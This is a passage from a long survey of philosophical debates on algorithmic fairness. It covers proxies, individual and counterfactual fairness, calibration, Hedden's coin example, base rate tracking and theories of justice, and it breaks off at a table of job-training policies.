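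On another account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose a software company's records show that graduates of women's colleges did badly there, but only because women in general did. The college is then a proxy for sex, and a ban on using sex would achieve little if the company could use the college instead. This account has an awkward result for postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race. A postcode also indicates wealth and income, which help to predict loan repayment in their own right, so on this account it is not a proxy.

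The legal scholar Deborah Hellman considers a postcode a proxy for race because past housing discrimination helps explain why the two are correlated. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson goes further and argues that a proxy need not correlate with the protected attribute at all.

Finally, some people think a feature becomes a proxy when somebody deliberately uses it to select for or against a group. In *Feeney*, the court saw no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted the preference to exclude women. This account fits machine learning badly, since training can give a postcode a large weight without anyone intending to select by race.

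Statistical fit is the easiest of these to apply to a dataset, because a computer can calculate correlations. Hellman's account comes closer to explaining what people dislike about using the postcode, but applying it requires knowledge of housing policy that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from pairs of people instead of lists of features. Their principle, individual fairness, is that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment:

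D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y on a scale chosen for the task, where 0 means they are alike in every relevant respect. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each possible outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two people's sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

Suppose a lender gains $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $500 on a default. Ana, Ben and Cleo have a 90, 60 and 20 percent chance of repaying. A regulator has defined the distance between two applicants as the difference between their chances, so Ben and Cleo are 0.4 apart.

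| | Chance of repaying | Expected profit from a loan | Chance of a loan, no constraint | Chance of a loan, individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | $400 | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 60% | $100 | 100% | 70% |
| Cleo | 20% | −$300 | 0% | 30% |

Without the constraint, the lender accepts Ana and Ben and expects to earn $500. But Ben's chance of a loan is then 1.0 higher than Cleo's, and the constraint allows a difference of only 0.4. The most profitable lending rule that satisfies the constraint for every pair uses lotteries and has an expected profit of $380. Dwork and colleagues showed that a computer can find such a rule efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity within fixed limits.

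An ordinary threshold will usually violate individual fairness. If the cut-off is 60 percent, applicants with a 59 and a 61 percent chance of repaying get opposite answers although they are only 0.02 apart. But individual fairness does protect against proxies. If two applicants have different postcodes but are at distance 0 by the regulator's measure, the lender must give them the same chance of a loan.

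Individual fairness does not by itself produce demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees nearly equal acceptance rates only when the groups are close, meaning that the members of one can be paired with similar members of the other. When the groups are further apart, an institution that wants equal rates has to relax the rule for some pairs of people. They showed how to do this while still treating similar people as similarly as possible, and called the result fair affirmative action.

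The main objection is that nobody can choose the distance without already knowing what is fair. Suppose two college applicants have test scores of 1,200 and 1,300, and the first comes from a disadvantaged group. Some admissions offices add points for disadvantage, in varying amounts. If this office adds 100, the two applicants are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of admission. If it adds nothing, it may prefer the second. People who disagree about affirmative action will disagree about the distance for the same reasons. The lending example has the same problem, because anyone who bases the distance on repayment assumes that whatever made repayment harder for Cleo may count against her.

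Dwork and colleagues concede that obtaining the measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organization could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Their suggestion would take the decision away from the lender and let other people argue about it, but it doesn't answer the objection.

### Between groups and individuals

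Even an agreed measure of how similar people are would be hard to enforce for every pair. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a learning algorithm that sees only a sample of people cannot guarantee that every pair is treated fairly under the measure. The paper's alternative, metric multifairness, requires that for each set of pairs in a large collection, the average difference in treatment exceed the average distance between the people by no more than a small tolerance. The paper shows that the algorithm then needs to know the distance for only a limited number of pairs. However, the two people in an individual pair can still be treated very unequally.

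Other researchers start from group measures to reach the same middle ground. Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Fairness Field Guide* that ordinary group measures protect only the average member of a group. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four categories: younger men, younger women, older men and older women. It accepts all of the younger men and older women and nobody else. Men and women both have an acceptance rate of 50 percent, as do younger and older people, yet no younger woman or older man is accepted. Subgroup fairness rules this out by applying a group measure to each of a large collection of overlapping groups, including combinations such as younger women.

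Multicalibration does the same with calibration. Suppose 100 borrowers have a score of 0.7 and 70 of them repay, so the score is right on average. If 50 of them are older women and only 25 of those repay, the score is too high for older women and too low for everyone else, 90 percent of whom repay. A multicalibrated model would have to give the two groups different scores, as long as older women are one of the groups in the collection.

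The collection can't include every possible group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for all of them. For example, the people who will repay are a group, and a score of 0.7 is too low for all of its members. In practice, the features must be able to identify each group, and the data must contain enough of its members. Somebody still has to choose which groups matter within those limits.

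### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, based their definition on what a person's protected attribute causes. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The part after the bar describes the actual person, who has features x and belongs to group a. The person's group stays the same on the left and becomes a′ on the right, which also changes everything the group causes. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′.

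To work out what would have changed, one needs a causal model, which consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables and equations that connect them. The researchers' main example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents:

race (A) → preference for red cars (X) ← aggressive driving (U) → accidents (Y)

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer can observe a driver's race and car, but not aggressiveness.

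To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose X = 2A + U and Y = U. A is 1 for the group that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else, and each group contains half of all drivers. U is aggressiveness, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Y is accident risk relative to the average driver.

For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, the first step, abduction, is to infer the background variable from what the insurer can see, which gives U = 3 − 2 = 1. The second step, action, is to set A to 0. The third, prediction, is to recalculate everything that depends on A. With the same aggressiveness and a different race, the driver's preference for red would have been X = 1.

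An insurer that leaves race out and fits a line to X alone gets Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5. This is unfair because it predicts a risk of 1 for the actual driver and 0 for the counterfactual one. Its average prediction is 0.5 for the group that likes red cars and −0.5 for everyone else, although both are equally safe. If the insurer includes race, the fitted line becomes Ŷ = X − 2A, which predicts 1 in both cases because the race term cancels the effect of race on car choice. Unawareness creates an unfairness that did not exist in the world, and the insurer needs to use race to avoid it.

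Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on data from 21,790 American law students, to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed race and sex had influenced all of these. One of their models inferred each student's underlying "knowledge" and predicted grades from that alone. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. To check whether predictions would change with a student's race, they simulated students from their own causal model, so the results depend on that model being right, which the check does not test.

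The red-car case is easy because race has no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, who then default on loans more often because they have no work. A counterfactually fair lender cannot take that extra risk into account, even though it is real. Kusner and colleagues think the lender should predict a corrected outcome, which depends only on things the protected attribute does not cause, instead of actual defaults. They think this makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant.

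The borrowers still have to live with the actual outcome. Silva (2024), who helped invent the definition, takes up this problem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. A business owner who faces prejudice from customers is more likely to fail, and a loan could leave them in debt. Silva suggests that public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks could cover part of the loss that would otherwise fall on the borrower. This is sensible, but it relies on institutions that the designer of a lending model doesn't control.

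### Allowing some causal routes

Not every effect of a protected attribute seems unfair. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Sex affected admission through the applicants' choice of department. A direct effect of sex, separate from that choice, would indicate discrimination by the admissions staff.

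Under plain counterfactual fairness, both routes are unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in this causal model, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if there are no hidden common causes. The overall gap would therefore count as unfair even if every department had treated men and women alike.

Path-specific versions avoid this by letting the analyst declare some routes acceptable. In a version given by Kusner and colleagues, the analyst changes the applicant's sex but keeps the department the applicant actually chose, so only the direct route can alter the prediction. The researchers considered the choice of department acceptable because it was under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks that schools and families steer girls away from certain subjects might count that route as unfair. The causal diagram shows which route they disagree about,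 but it cannot settle who is right.

### Is it demographic parity after all?

In the red-car example, the fair prediction equals aggressiveness, which has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that this happens in general. A counterfactually fair model bases its predictions on background variables, which are independent of the protected attribute, so the predictions are too.

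They also argued for the converse, that any model satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model. The model's output is unrelated to the group, so if the output is treated as the background variable, one can write down a causal model in which changing the group does not change it. If this is right, the causal modelling adds little to demographic parity. In their experiments, two simple methods for demographic parity also did better than three methods presented as counterfactually fair.

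Silva accepts the first argument only for simple cases such as the red car. A model might instead use the race of an applicant's mother. The applicant's race doesn't cause the mother's race, so the definition permits its use unless someone lists it as a protected attribute too. But predictions based on it will differ between racial groups. Silva also objects to the experiments, because one of the three supposedly counterfactual methods was plain unawareness.

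Silva argues that a model can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, a model could rank each applicant within their own sex, so that a woman in the top tenth of women gets the same prediction as a man in the top tenth of men. This satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair to her only if she would also have been in the top tenth had she been a man. Silva represents this with a correlation between the scores the same person would get as a woman and as a man. If the correlation is 1, she would have had the same rank among men, and if it is 0, her rank among women does not help predict her rank among men. Nobody can measure this correlation, because no one is observed as both.

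Silva's logic is right. Rosenblatt and Witter had noted that their result depends on being free to choose the causal model, and a model invented to make a prediction pass is not evidence about what causes what. But Silva's example also shows a weakness in counterfactual fairness, which differs from ranking people within their groups only because of an assumption that no experiment can test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, when they described such assumptions as conjectures, open to revision.

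### Can race or sex be switched?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a more basic objection. A causal diagram assumes modularity, meaning that one can change any one arrow without changing the others. For Berkeley, an analyst might imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then compare what happens if they all report their sex as male or all as female. This treats sex as a physical trait, like shoe size, that then causes social effects.

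Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. A triangle's three sides don't cause it to be a triangle, and nobody can remove one and still have a triangle. Similarly, if part of being male in a society is that people expect you to study mathematics, one can't hold a person's field of study fixed, switch their sex and still be talking about sex as that society understands it. These social meanings also make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, worse than an irrational dislike of some physical feature. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore want researchers to begin with a diagram of what makes up the group, and only then debate which treatment of it is fair.

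The practice they criticize remains common. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) tests software by switching a person's sex and any features that logically have to change with it, such as "husband" to "wife", while keeping everything else the same, including income and education. The paper cites counterfactual fairness as its basis, but its test differs because the original definition also changes whatever the protected attribute causes. In the red-car example, switching race but keeping the car the same would pass the unfair prediction, which ignores race, and fail the fair one, which uses race to correct for the car.

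Defenders of causal methods reply that race can be a cause even if nobody can change all of it at once. Kusner and colleagues treat "race" as shorthand for many more specific things, some of which people can change. For instance, researchers have put randomly chosen names on job applications to change how employers perceive an applicant's race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Naftali Weinberger similarly argues that causal analysis of discrimination still works if it focuses on the signals of race or sex.

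This reply works well for an employer who reads a name and reacts to it. It helps much less with the law school model, which has to estimate what a student's grades would have been if race had never affected their schooling, and changing the name on a form doesn't correspond to that. A longer list of specific causes also doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that some of the supposed effects of race are not effects at all. Silva dismisses the claim that race is too complex to be a cause as an old fallacy, and complexity alone would be a poor argument, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection doesn't depend on it.

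Their objection extends to group measures, which also sort people by a label in the data. The strong version is that we can learn nothing about fairness between real social groups from equal rates between labeled groups. The weaker version is that anyone who reports such rates should explain what they take race or sex to be, and defend that view.

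## Does an unequal statistic make a system unfair?

It is hard to judge whether a gap between races or sexes is unfair in itself, because people disagree about what these groups are and many of their members have already suffered injustice. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore used groups that nobody has reason to care about, formed by randomly assigning people to two rooms. He collected eleven criteria from the literature, each requiring some statistic to be equal across groups, and argued that a perfectly fair predictor can violate ten of them at once.

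Whether an unequal statistic makes a system unfair depends on whether equality is a necessary condition of fairness or only evidence of it. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects women at a higher rate than men. If equal error rates are necessary for fairness, the model is unfair whatever explains the gap. If they are only evidence of fairness, the gap is a reason to investigate, but the model may turn out to be fair. Fleisher points out in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that people who use these criteria usually treat them as more than evidence. ProPublica inferred from unequal false positive rates that COMPAS was biased, which follows only if equal rates are necessary. Engineers who train a model to satisfy a criterion and then call it fair assume that the criterion is sufficient.

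### People, coins and rooms

In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin at random and goes to room A or room B, also at random. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coins will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

In room A, 12 of the 20 people have a coin labelled with a 0.75 chance of heads, and the other 8 have one labelled 0.125. Room B also has 20 people, 10 with a coin labelled 0.6 and 10 with one labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the 12 people predicted to get heads do so, as does 1 of the other 8. In room B, 6 of the 10 people predicted to get heads do so, as do 4 of the other 10.

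| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of predicted tails that are tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
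| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The rows after the first show ten of Hedden's criteria, and the rooms differ on all of them. The differences come from infra-marginality, because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to 50/50. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, since half the people in each room get heads. Only calibration within groups is satisfied, because every score is the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

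Yet nobody in room B has reason to complain. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the one feature that matters, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair, so he also rejects the weaker idea that each violation is a small unfairness outweighed by something else.

Hedden argues that even if prizes and penalties depended on the score, people would not be worse off because of their room. This answers the objection that nothing can be unfair here because nobody acts on the predictions. He also notes that some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone by itself. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Her assumption that he was staff seems objectionable whatever she did next.

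The example also works if the coins are replaced with real borrowers who have calibrated default scores and are sent to the two rooms at random. Some of them may be poor because of past injustice, but the scores still aren't unfair to anyone for being in room B.

### What the example proves

Hedden concludes that none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. By unfairness he means unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. He accepts that violating one of the criteria may be evidence of something unfair, such as the use of a proxy. He also doubts that calibration is sufficient, because fairness may also depend on how an algorithm reaches its scores.

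The coin example does not support calibration, because calibration cannot fail when the scores are the true chances. Hedden argues for it on other grounds. Like Pleiss and colleagues, he worries that anyone reading a miscalibrated score would have to take the person's group into account, which seems to him like treating people differently because of their group. To avoid this, a score only has to indicate the same probability in every group, whether or not that probability equals the score. Philosophers call this requirement weak calibration.

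Calibration can conflict with the rule that a predictor should not use a person's group. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated within both rooms. Hedden suggests this may be a real dilemma, but he would drop the rule against using the group if he had to give up one of the two requirements.

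He admits that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk than his rooms do. A gap in error rates between two such groups would be harder to explain without unfairness, so his example is consistent with treating a gap as serious evidence of it.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi accept Hedden's argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning. In *People are not coins*, her summary of their work, Hertweck (2023) distinguishes predictions based on one person's data from predictions based on many people's. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but no borrower takes out a thousand loans, so a lender has to judge each borrower by what others did. The group criteria might still be necessary for predictions of this kind to be fair.

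Fleisher answers with a modified example in which a factory makes the coins in batches. Every coin in a batch has the same bias, and the labels come from tosses of earlier coins in the batch. Each coin's prediction is now based on other coins, but the rates and the verdict stay the same. This meets the objection as stated. But the new labels are still as good as labels can be for both rooms, while a lender's data may be much better for some groups than for others.

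Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, base their account on that difference. They consider a model just only if improving its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups would make it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works less well for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers have treated lighter skin as normal. The gap is avoidable, and it both comes from an existing injustice and helps sustain it. This is worse if a government or a large technology company endorses the model.

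The coin predictor passes this test because nobody could improve its performance for room B. Lazar and Stone see its unequal errors as an innocent statistical artifact among groups with no history of injustice. They object to drawing conclusions about real groups from a case that lacks what makes real gaps unjust. Hedden could accept this, since a criterion that isn't necessary in every possible case may still matter in a particular society. But their test is hard to apply, because an auditor would have to know how much better the model could be and decide what counts as a disproportionate decline.

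### Do calibrated scores mean the same for everyone?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the reason Hedden gives for calibration. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to the same number of people in each of eight groups, defined by race, sex and age (20 or 35). The tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. One of the people who score 8 is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman.

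| People with a score of 8 who are | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| 20 years old | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female and 20 years old | 70% |

We cannot tell from calibration by race which of these figures is Emily's own risk. Probability theorists call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, the probability may differ depending on which group is used, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the right one. Checking calibration for more groups helps only if they include the right group for every person scored. Anyone who knew how to find that group could use its rate directly, and would not need the reassurance that calibration is supposed to give.

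Hedden might reply that he is concerned only with people being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Hu answers that a judge who acts on the score alone treats Emily no more as a woman than as a 20-year-old. No statistic about one of her groups can show that she was treated badly because she belongs to it.

The case for calibration still partly holds, because a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race has no reason to adjust this tool's scores by race. A judge who also knows the defendant's sex does have a reason, because among women with a score of 8, the outcome occurs for 70 percent of Black women and 65 percent of white women. Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. Her argument weakens the case for treating calibration as special, but it does not support the ten criteria that failed in the coin example.

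Fleisher goes further and denies that calibration is necessary for fairness. In his example, a city has to decide which houses need their lead paint removed. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, removal is cheap, and missing a house could poison a child. The city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10, so the same score corresponds to a higher probability of lead in Black homeowners' houses, yet nobody is treated unfairly. However, the 10 works as an instruction to treat the house, not as an estimate of risk, so Hedden could reply that the example shows a fair decision but doesn't refute his claim about predictions.

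### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva thinks weak calibration misses an obvious kind of unfairness. He imagines a bank that scores applicants by zip code alone to discriminate against Black applicants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants live in a zip code where 10 percent of borrowers of each race default. The rest live in a zip code where 12 percent of each race default. The bank gives people in the first zip code a risk score of 10 percent and people in the second a score of 40 percent. At each score, Black and white applicants default at the same rate, so weak calibration holds. But the average score is 16 percent for white applicants and 34 percent for Black applicants, a gap of 18 points, although their actual default rates differ by only 1.2 points.

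Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, rules this out. The difference between two groups' average scores has to equal the difference between their base rates:

average score of a − average score of b = p_a − p_b

Eva reasons that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must match a difference between the groups. The coin predictor satisfies this criterion too, since the average score and the base rate are both 50 percent in each room. Eva's later paper, *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that the criterion is closely related to the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, which also compares a difference in treatment with a difference between the people treated.

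Eva also uses base rates to argue that calibration is not necessary for fairness. Suppose an insurer gives drivers a risk score of 5 percent if they have good credit and 10 percent if they have bad credit. For old drivers, the true risks are 2.5 and 5 percent. For young drivers, the risk is 3.75 percent whatever their credit. Young drivers are therefore riskier than old drivers with the same score when that score is 5 percent, and less risky when it is 10 percent. If the four groups are the same size, these differences cancel out, and both age groups have the same average score and the same base rate. Eva considers the insurer fair to young and old drivers. Hu disagrees, because the insurer divides young drivers by a feature that is unrelated to their risk. Hu has a point, since a young driver with bad credit gains little from the lower scores given to other young drivers.

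The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions Eva's starting point. Airport staff scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are much less likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think this is fair because it ignores that difference.

Base rate tracking doesn't escape the conflict with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that it is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. The reason is easy to see with the average scores that Kleinberg and colleagues used in their proof. If people with the outcome average y in both groups and people without it average x, the groups' overall averages differ by

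(p_a − p_b) × (y − x)

Base rate tracking requires this to equal p_a − p_b. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1, which again requires perfect prediction. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduced another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that can hold together with equalized odds. This compatibility makes Spanning easier to satisfy, but it does not settle whether fairness requires Spanning.

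### What errors cost, and who pays

The philosophers who defend comparing error rates are mostly concerned with decisions. A court that sets a cut-off has to weigh jailing someone harmless against releasing someone dangerous, and it should weigh these mistakes the same way for everyone. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a possible sign of unequal weighing. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants.

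Hellman treats such a gap as only suggestive, because the ratio also depends on base rates. ProPublica applied the same cut-off to both groups, so the gap does not show that anyone cared less about jailing Black defendants by mistake. The coin example gives further reason for caution, because the ratios there are 3 and 1 even though both rooms have the same base rate and cut-off.

Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, also treat unequal ratios as a first sign of unfairness. They think fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes each group gets. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who fail to show us the goodwill we can demand of them. Their theory explains why two courts with identical error rates might differ in fairness. But how much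 a decision-maker cares is hard to observe, and a court could care equally about everyone and still rely on a tool that serves one group badly.

Robert Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and cost of error, and that this can justify unequal thresholds. Suppose a judge thinks it is as bad to jail someone who would not have reoffended as to release someone who does. The judge should then jail defendants whose risk is above 50 percent. If a mistaken jailing does twice as much harm to poor defendants, perhaps because they lose homes they cannot replace, their threshold should rise to 67 percent, where a 33 percent chance of the doubled harm is as bad as a 67 percent chance of the harm from a mistaken release. A poor defendant with a 60 percent risk would go home, while a richer one with the same risk would go to jail. On Long's view this is fair, but it requires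 someone to estimate the harm of jail for whole groups, and the estimate for poor defendants may overstate the harm to those whose families can take them in.

Living in a poor neighborhood predicts defaulting on a loan, so a poor person who would repay has trouble distinguishing herself from neighbors who would not. David Gray Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. A calibrated score does not prevent it, because the score can be accurate for the neighborhood on average and still lead a lender to turn her down.

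Grant therefore defends a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of fair procedure. In his version, whether a person qualifies for the better treatment is already settled when the decision is made and doesn't depend on later luck. The coin example doesn't count against this version. If a "heads person" is someone whose coin favors heads, however it lands, the predictor classifies everyone in both rooms correctly and all the error rates are zero. But nobody can check the revised criterion directly. Court records, for example, show who was arrested again, not who was disposed to reoffend when the judge decided. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also starts from the fair allocation of the risk of error, but uses causal relations between the protected attribute and the predictor to decide which allocations are fair.

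### Comparing only people who match

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, hopes to keep both equalized odds and predictive parity by changing who is compared. An auditor would pair Black and white applicants who are alike in every other respect, then check both criteria within the matched groups instead of comparing all Black applicants with all white ones. If matching gives the two groups the same base rate, the theorems showing that these criteria conflict no longer apply.

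But the auditor must decide what counts as alike. An audit that compares low-income Black applicants only with low-income white applicants cannot detect unfairness that arises from differences in income. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that matching assumes one can separate race from the traits that go with it, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny. Fleisher adds that real data often won't meet the method's assumptions, and that counterexamples remain even for matched groups.

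### Gaps as evidence

Fleisher concludes that these criteria, including calibration, are at most evidence of whether a system is fair. A criterion can be worth checking even if some fair systems violate it and some unfair ones satisfy it. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are good evidence of guilt, although a guilty person may have worn gloves and an innocent one may own the knife.

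To use a criterion as evidence, one works out what results a fair system would produce, given the moral considerations that matter in the situation and what is known about its causes. If a credit score is meant to help borrowers judge whether they can afford a loan, a fair score should be equally informative for Black and white borrowers, so poor calibration would suggest unfairness. If the two groups default at different rates, one should also expect a fair score to have unequal false positive rates, so finding them would not suggest unfairness. For pretrial detention, Fleisher expects a fair system to have roughly equal false positive rates, since false positives jail people needlessly. He thinks the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is strong enough evidence of unfairness to outweigh the tool's calibration.

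That judgment is about more than the software. Fleisher thinks the difference in rearrest rates reflects injustice, such as biased policing or a lack of economic opportunity, and that a risk score could meet both criteria in a just society. Someone who accepts this could still agree with Hedden that the unfairness is in the society, not the score.

Equalizing a statistic can remove the evidence of unfairness without removing the unfairness. A county could equalize the false positive rates in ProPublica's data by giving white defendants higher scores, which would flag about 318 more white defendants who had no new arrest and leave no Black defendant better off. Fleisher calls this news management. He thinks forcing a model to satisfy a criterion makes sense only if it also changes whatever made the system unfair, as it might if poor training data had distorted the scores.

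The evidential view handles the counterexamples better than its rivals but gives less guidance. Two people who expect different results from a fair court will interpret the same gap differently, and they can't use the statistic to determine which expectation is right.

### Predictions and decisions

Some of these philosophers are answering different questions. Hellman links equal predictive accuracy to what a judge ought to believe about a defendant, and error rates to what the judge ought to do. Hedden's argument is about predictions, so it doesn't refute Long's claim about where courts should set their thresholds. Hedden mentions different thresholds for different groups as one possible response to unjust results.

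The same errors can also be harmful in one use and harmless in another, so a complaint about false positives is usually about the decision based on the prediction. Fleisher repeats an example from Clinton Castro in which a city gives a limited number of vouchers for free anger management counseling to defendants with a high predicted risk of violence. More men than women commit violent offenses, so harmless men are more likely than harmless women to get a voucher by mistake. Few people would call this unfair to the men, but the same false positive rates would seem much worse if the city were handing out jail terms.

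Hedden, Eva and Hu's disputes over calibration and base rate tracking are about what a predictive score should convey before anyone acts on it, so changing the threshold or the penalty would not settle them. Lazar and Stone also judge predictions separately from decisions, although they take social injustice into account. They worry that if a model counts as good because it leads to the right decisions, nobody can justify those decisions by pointing to the model. They also don't want engineers to pursue their own idea of a just society by adjusting scores, which could bypass the democratic process. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, draws a similar line between fair procedure and just distribution, and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion.

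Hedden compares the choice to congestion pricing, a charge for driving in a city at busy times. The charge falls hardest on low-income drivers, but a government can keep it and cut their income tax instead of designing a complicated charge to reduce both traffic and inequality. Likewise, a legislature could leave a risk score alone and reform bail. But a company that sells risk scores cannot reform bail, and the legislature may refuse to. Hedden accepts that in some such cases there is good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair, because its use harms a disadvantaged group and nobody will prevent the harm another way.

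## What do theories of justice ask of a prediction system?

To call a risk score fair and still object to the harm it does, Hedden needs a separate view of what society owes people. Political philosophers have developed many such views, and Binns (2018) drew on them in *Fairness in Machine Learning* to argue that computer scientists use "fairness" as a placeholder for several ideas about equality.

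Some philosophers would equalize welfare, others resources such as income, and others capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do. A loan decision mainly affects resources, while a ban from an online forum may affect welfare more. Most fairness measures ignore these differences and treat every favorable decision as equally valuable to everyone.

The right kind of equality may also depend on the setting. Binns takes up the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice. For example, testing job applicants seems fair even though some will fail, but testing voters seems wrong even if everyone may take the test, because the right to vote shouldn't depend on talent. If Walzer is right, a fairness measure that suits hiring may not suit civil rights.

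### Opportunity, luck and the worst off

Formal equality of opportunity requires employers to consider everyone and hire the best-qualified applicants. The American philosopher John Rawls thought this was too weak. His principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same native talent and motivation have the same prospects, whatever their parents' social class.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, linked fairness measures to theories of justice, matching demographic parity with equality between groups, individual fairness with equality between persons, and the measure called equal opportunity with Rawls. The last match is doubtful. Suppose two social classes each have 100 equally talented and motivated people, but 60 from the richer class and 30 from the poorer one got the training a job requires. An employer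 who hires 80 percent of the trained people from each class satisfies the equal opportunity measure, but 48 of the richer people and 24 of the poorer ones get jobs, which Rawls's principle forbids. The measure is closer to formal equality of opportunity, which Rawls rejected.

Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from people's choices and want to correct those that come from luck. Binns applies this distinction to the information a model uses. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about crime in a defendant's family and neighborhood, which the defendant may not have chosen, so a luck egalitarian would object to these questions even if the answers were unrelated to race. But choice is sometimes a poor guide. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarians would not compensate people who give up paid work to care for relatives. Similarly, it seems wrong to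 raise someone's risk score for staying in a high-crime neighborhood when they might have stayed to help improve it. A dataset also rarely shows which of a person's circumstances they chose.

Other theories concern how well off people end up. Rawls's difference principle allows inequality only if it benefits the worst-off group as much as possible. The general form of this rule, maximin, is to choose the option that is best for the worst off. Prioritarians add up everyone's benefits but give extra weight to the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) turns each of these into a criterion for a group's expected utility, the average benefit its members get from the decisions. Suppose a city can use a model in three ways to assign job training to two groups of equal size.

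| Average gain in yearly income | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | $500 | $500 |
| Policy 2 | $900 | $600 |
| Policy 3 | $1,400 | $400 |

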